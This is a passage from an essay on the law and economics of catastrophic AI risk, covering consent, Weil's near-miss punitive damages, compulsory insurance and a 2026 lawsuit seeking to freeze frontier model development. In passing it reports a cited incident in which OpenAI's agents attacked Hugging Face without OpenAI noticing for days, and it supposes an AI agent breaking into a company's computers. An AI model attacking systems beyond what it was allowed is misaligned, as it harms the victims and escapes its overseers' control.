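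Someone injured by a careless driver can claim damages even if they never agreed to the risk. Compensation can't work this way for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Future generations also can't consent to the risk or sue over it. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, noted that about 100 billion people have lived so far and that extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after.

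Defenders of AI development can reply that the gains would be shared too, and the most important ones would be. A person with incurable cancer who owns no shares would gain more from a cure than any shareholder would gain from the profits. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations suggests that customers usually get most of the value of a new technology. It is less certain whether people in poor countries could afford the cures. But even a benefit that reaches everyone isn't the same as consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds, and Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery leaves out this need for consent.

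A surgeon needs consent from only one patient. If every person on Earth could veto advanced AI, one refusal would deny its benefits to everyone who wanted them. Another reply is that not building it also imposes losses without consent, on people who will die of diseases it might have cured.

The argument that forgoing advanced AI imposes losses on people it might have helped, such as cancer patients, is stronger against a government than against a company. A company that chooses not to build the technology imposes nothing on these patients, just as a shoe company imposes nothing on them by not making medicine, unless it owed them a cure. A government that bans the technology stops others from trying to help the patients, and has to justify that to them. Someone who sees no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one will reject this distinction and will have to compare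 the number of lives on each side.

The argument from consent is most persuasive when it is about who should decide. Even if a developer has correctly worked out that building advanced AI would benefit humanity on average, it doesn't follow that the developer may take the gamble on humanity's behalf. Legislatures decide whether to accept the risks of dams and nuclear power stations, often over the objections of people who live nearby. They would also be a better authority on advanced AI than a board of directors, although most of the people at risk can't vote in the countries where the leading laboratories are.

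### Making developers account for other people's losses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because the developer and the victims might not exist afterward. If a system caused an accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that its developer risked.

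Suppose the company with $100 billion builds a system that has a 0.01% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but under ordinary liability the company's is only $10 million. If there is also a 20% chance of a near miss, for which a court would award $50 billion, the company's expected payment for near misses is $10 billion. That gives it about the right incentive to be careful, and it could afford the $50 billion award.

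The method fails at the original 1% risk. Society's expected loss is $1 trillion, so the damages for a near miss would have to be $5 trillion, fifty times what the company owns. No scheme that takes money only from the company can raise its expected loss above the $100 billion it owns. Weil's proposal would still raise that expected loss well above $1 billion, which might be enough to deter the company, but it works best against developers whose systems aren't very dangerous.

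Punitive damages for near misses also face legal and practical difficulties. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and does $10 million of damage, that suggests a ceiling of about $90 million, though courts may take some account of the harm that could have happened. Someone would also have to work out how close the break-in came to a catastrophe. Developers would have a new reason to hide near misses, and there would be none to punish if the first serious failure were fatal.

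Compulsory insurance makes companies pay premiums before any accident happens. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a requirement tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they can't, it tends to reduce safety, because a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one and no longer risks its own money. Insurers would therefore need to be able to inspect a developer's safety work, and CSIS says the cyber insurance market never developed that kind of checking. Shavell adds that a requirement may exclude companies with few assets from worthwhile activities. In AI, that could leave only a few very large companies.

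Insurers' limited capacity is the larger problem. If the company's 1% risk recurred every year and insurers could somehow provide $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. That is ten times what the company would otherwise expect to lose, but only 1% of society's expected loss. The fair premium for extinction is zero, because no one would be left to make a claim. Compulsory insurance could do a lot to prevent large accidents that leave survivors, and some of the precautions insurers asked for might also make extinction less likely. But insurers would have no financial reason to ask for precautions that only reduced the risk of extinction.

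On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco for an injunction to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). This kind of court order doesn't depend on what anyone can pay. The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and name five practices as unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November.

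Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's 25% figure, Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. He may have been joking, but the remark describes the gap between private gains and public losses. The complaint also cites recent incidents, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI discovered only days later.

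These warnings show that the leaders knew about the danger, but not that building AI is unlawful, and most of the leaders also say that they expect the benefits to be greater. Private plaintiffs under this California statute must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, which is a difficulty when the main harm hasn't happened. A judge would also have to consider what patients and customers would lose from a freeze, and an order against five companies wouldn't bind developers abroad. The plaintiffs reject the usual excuse that someone else would build it anyway, writing that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable".

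The lawsuit may also discourage companies from being honest about AI risks. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that its public statements about these risks "may be used against us in litigation". Less than three weeks later, the complaint quoted both Amodei's estimate and the company's statement about insurance. If such quotations help win cases, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving probabilities of catastrophe, and outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a company is taking the danger into account at all.
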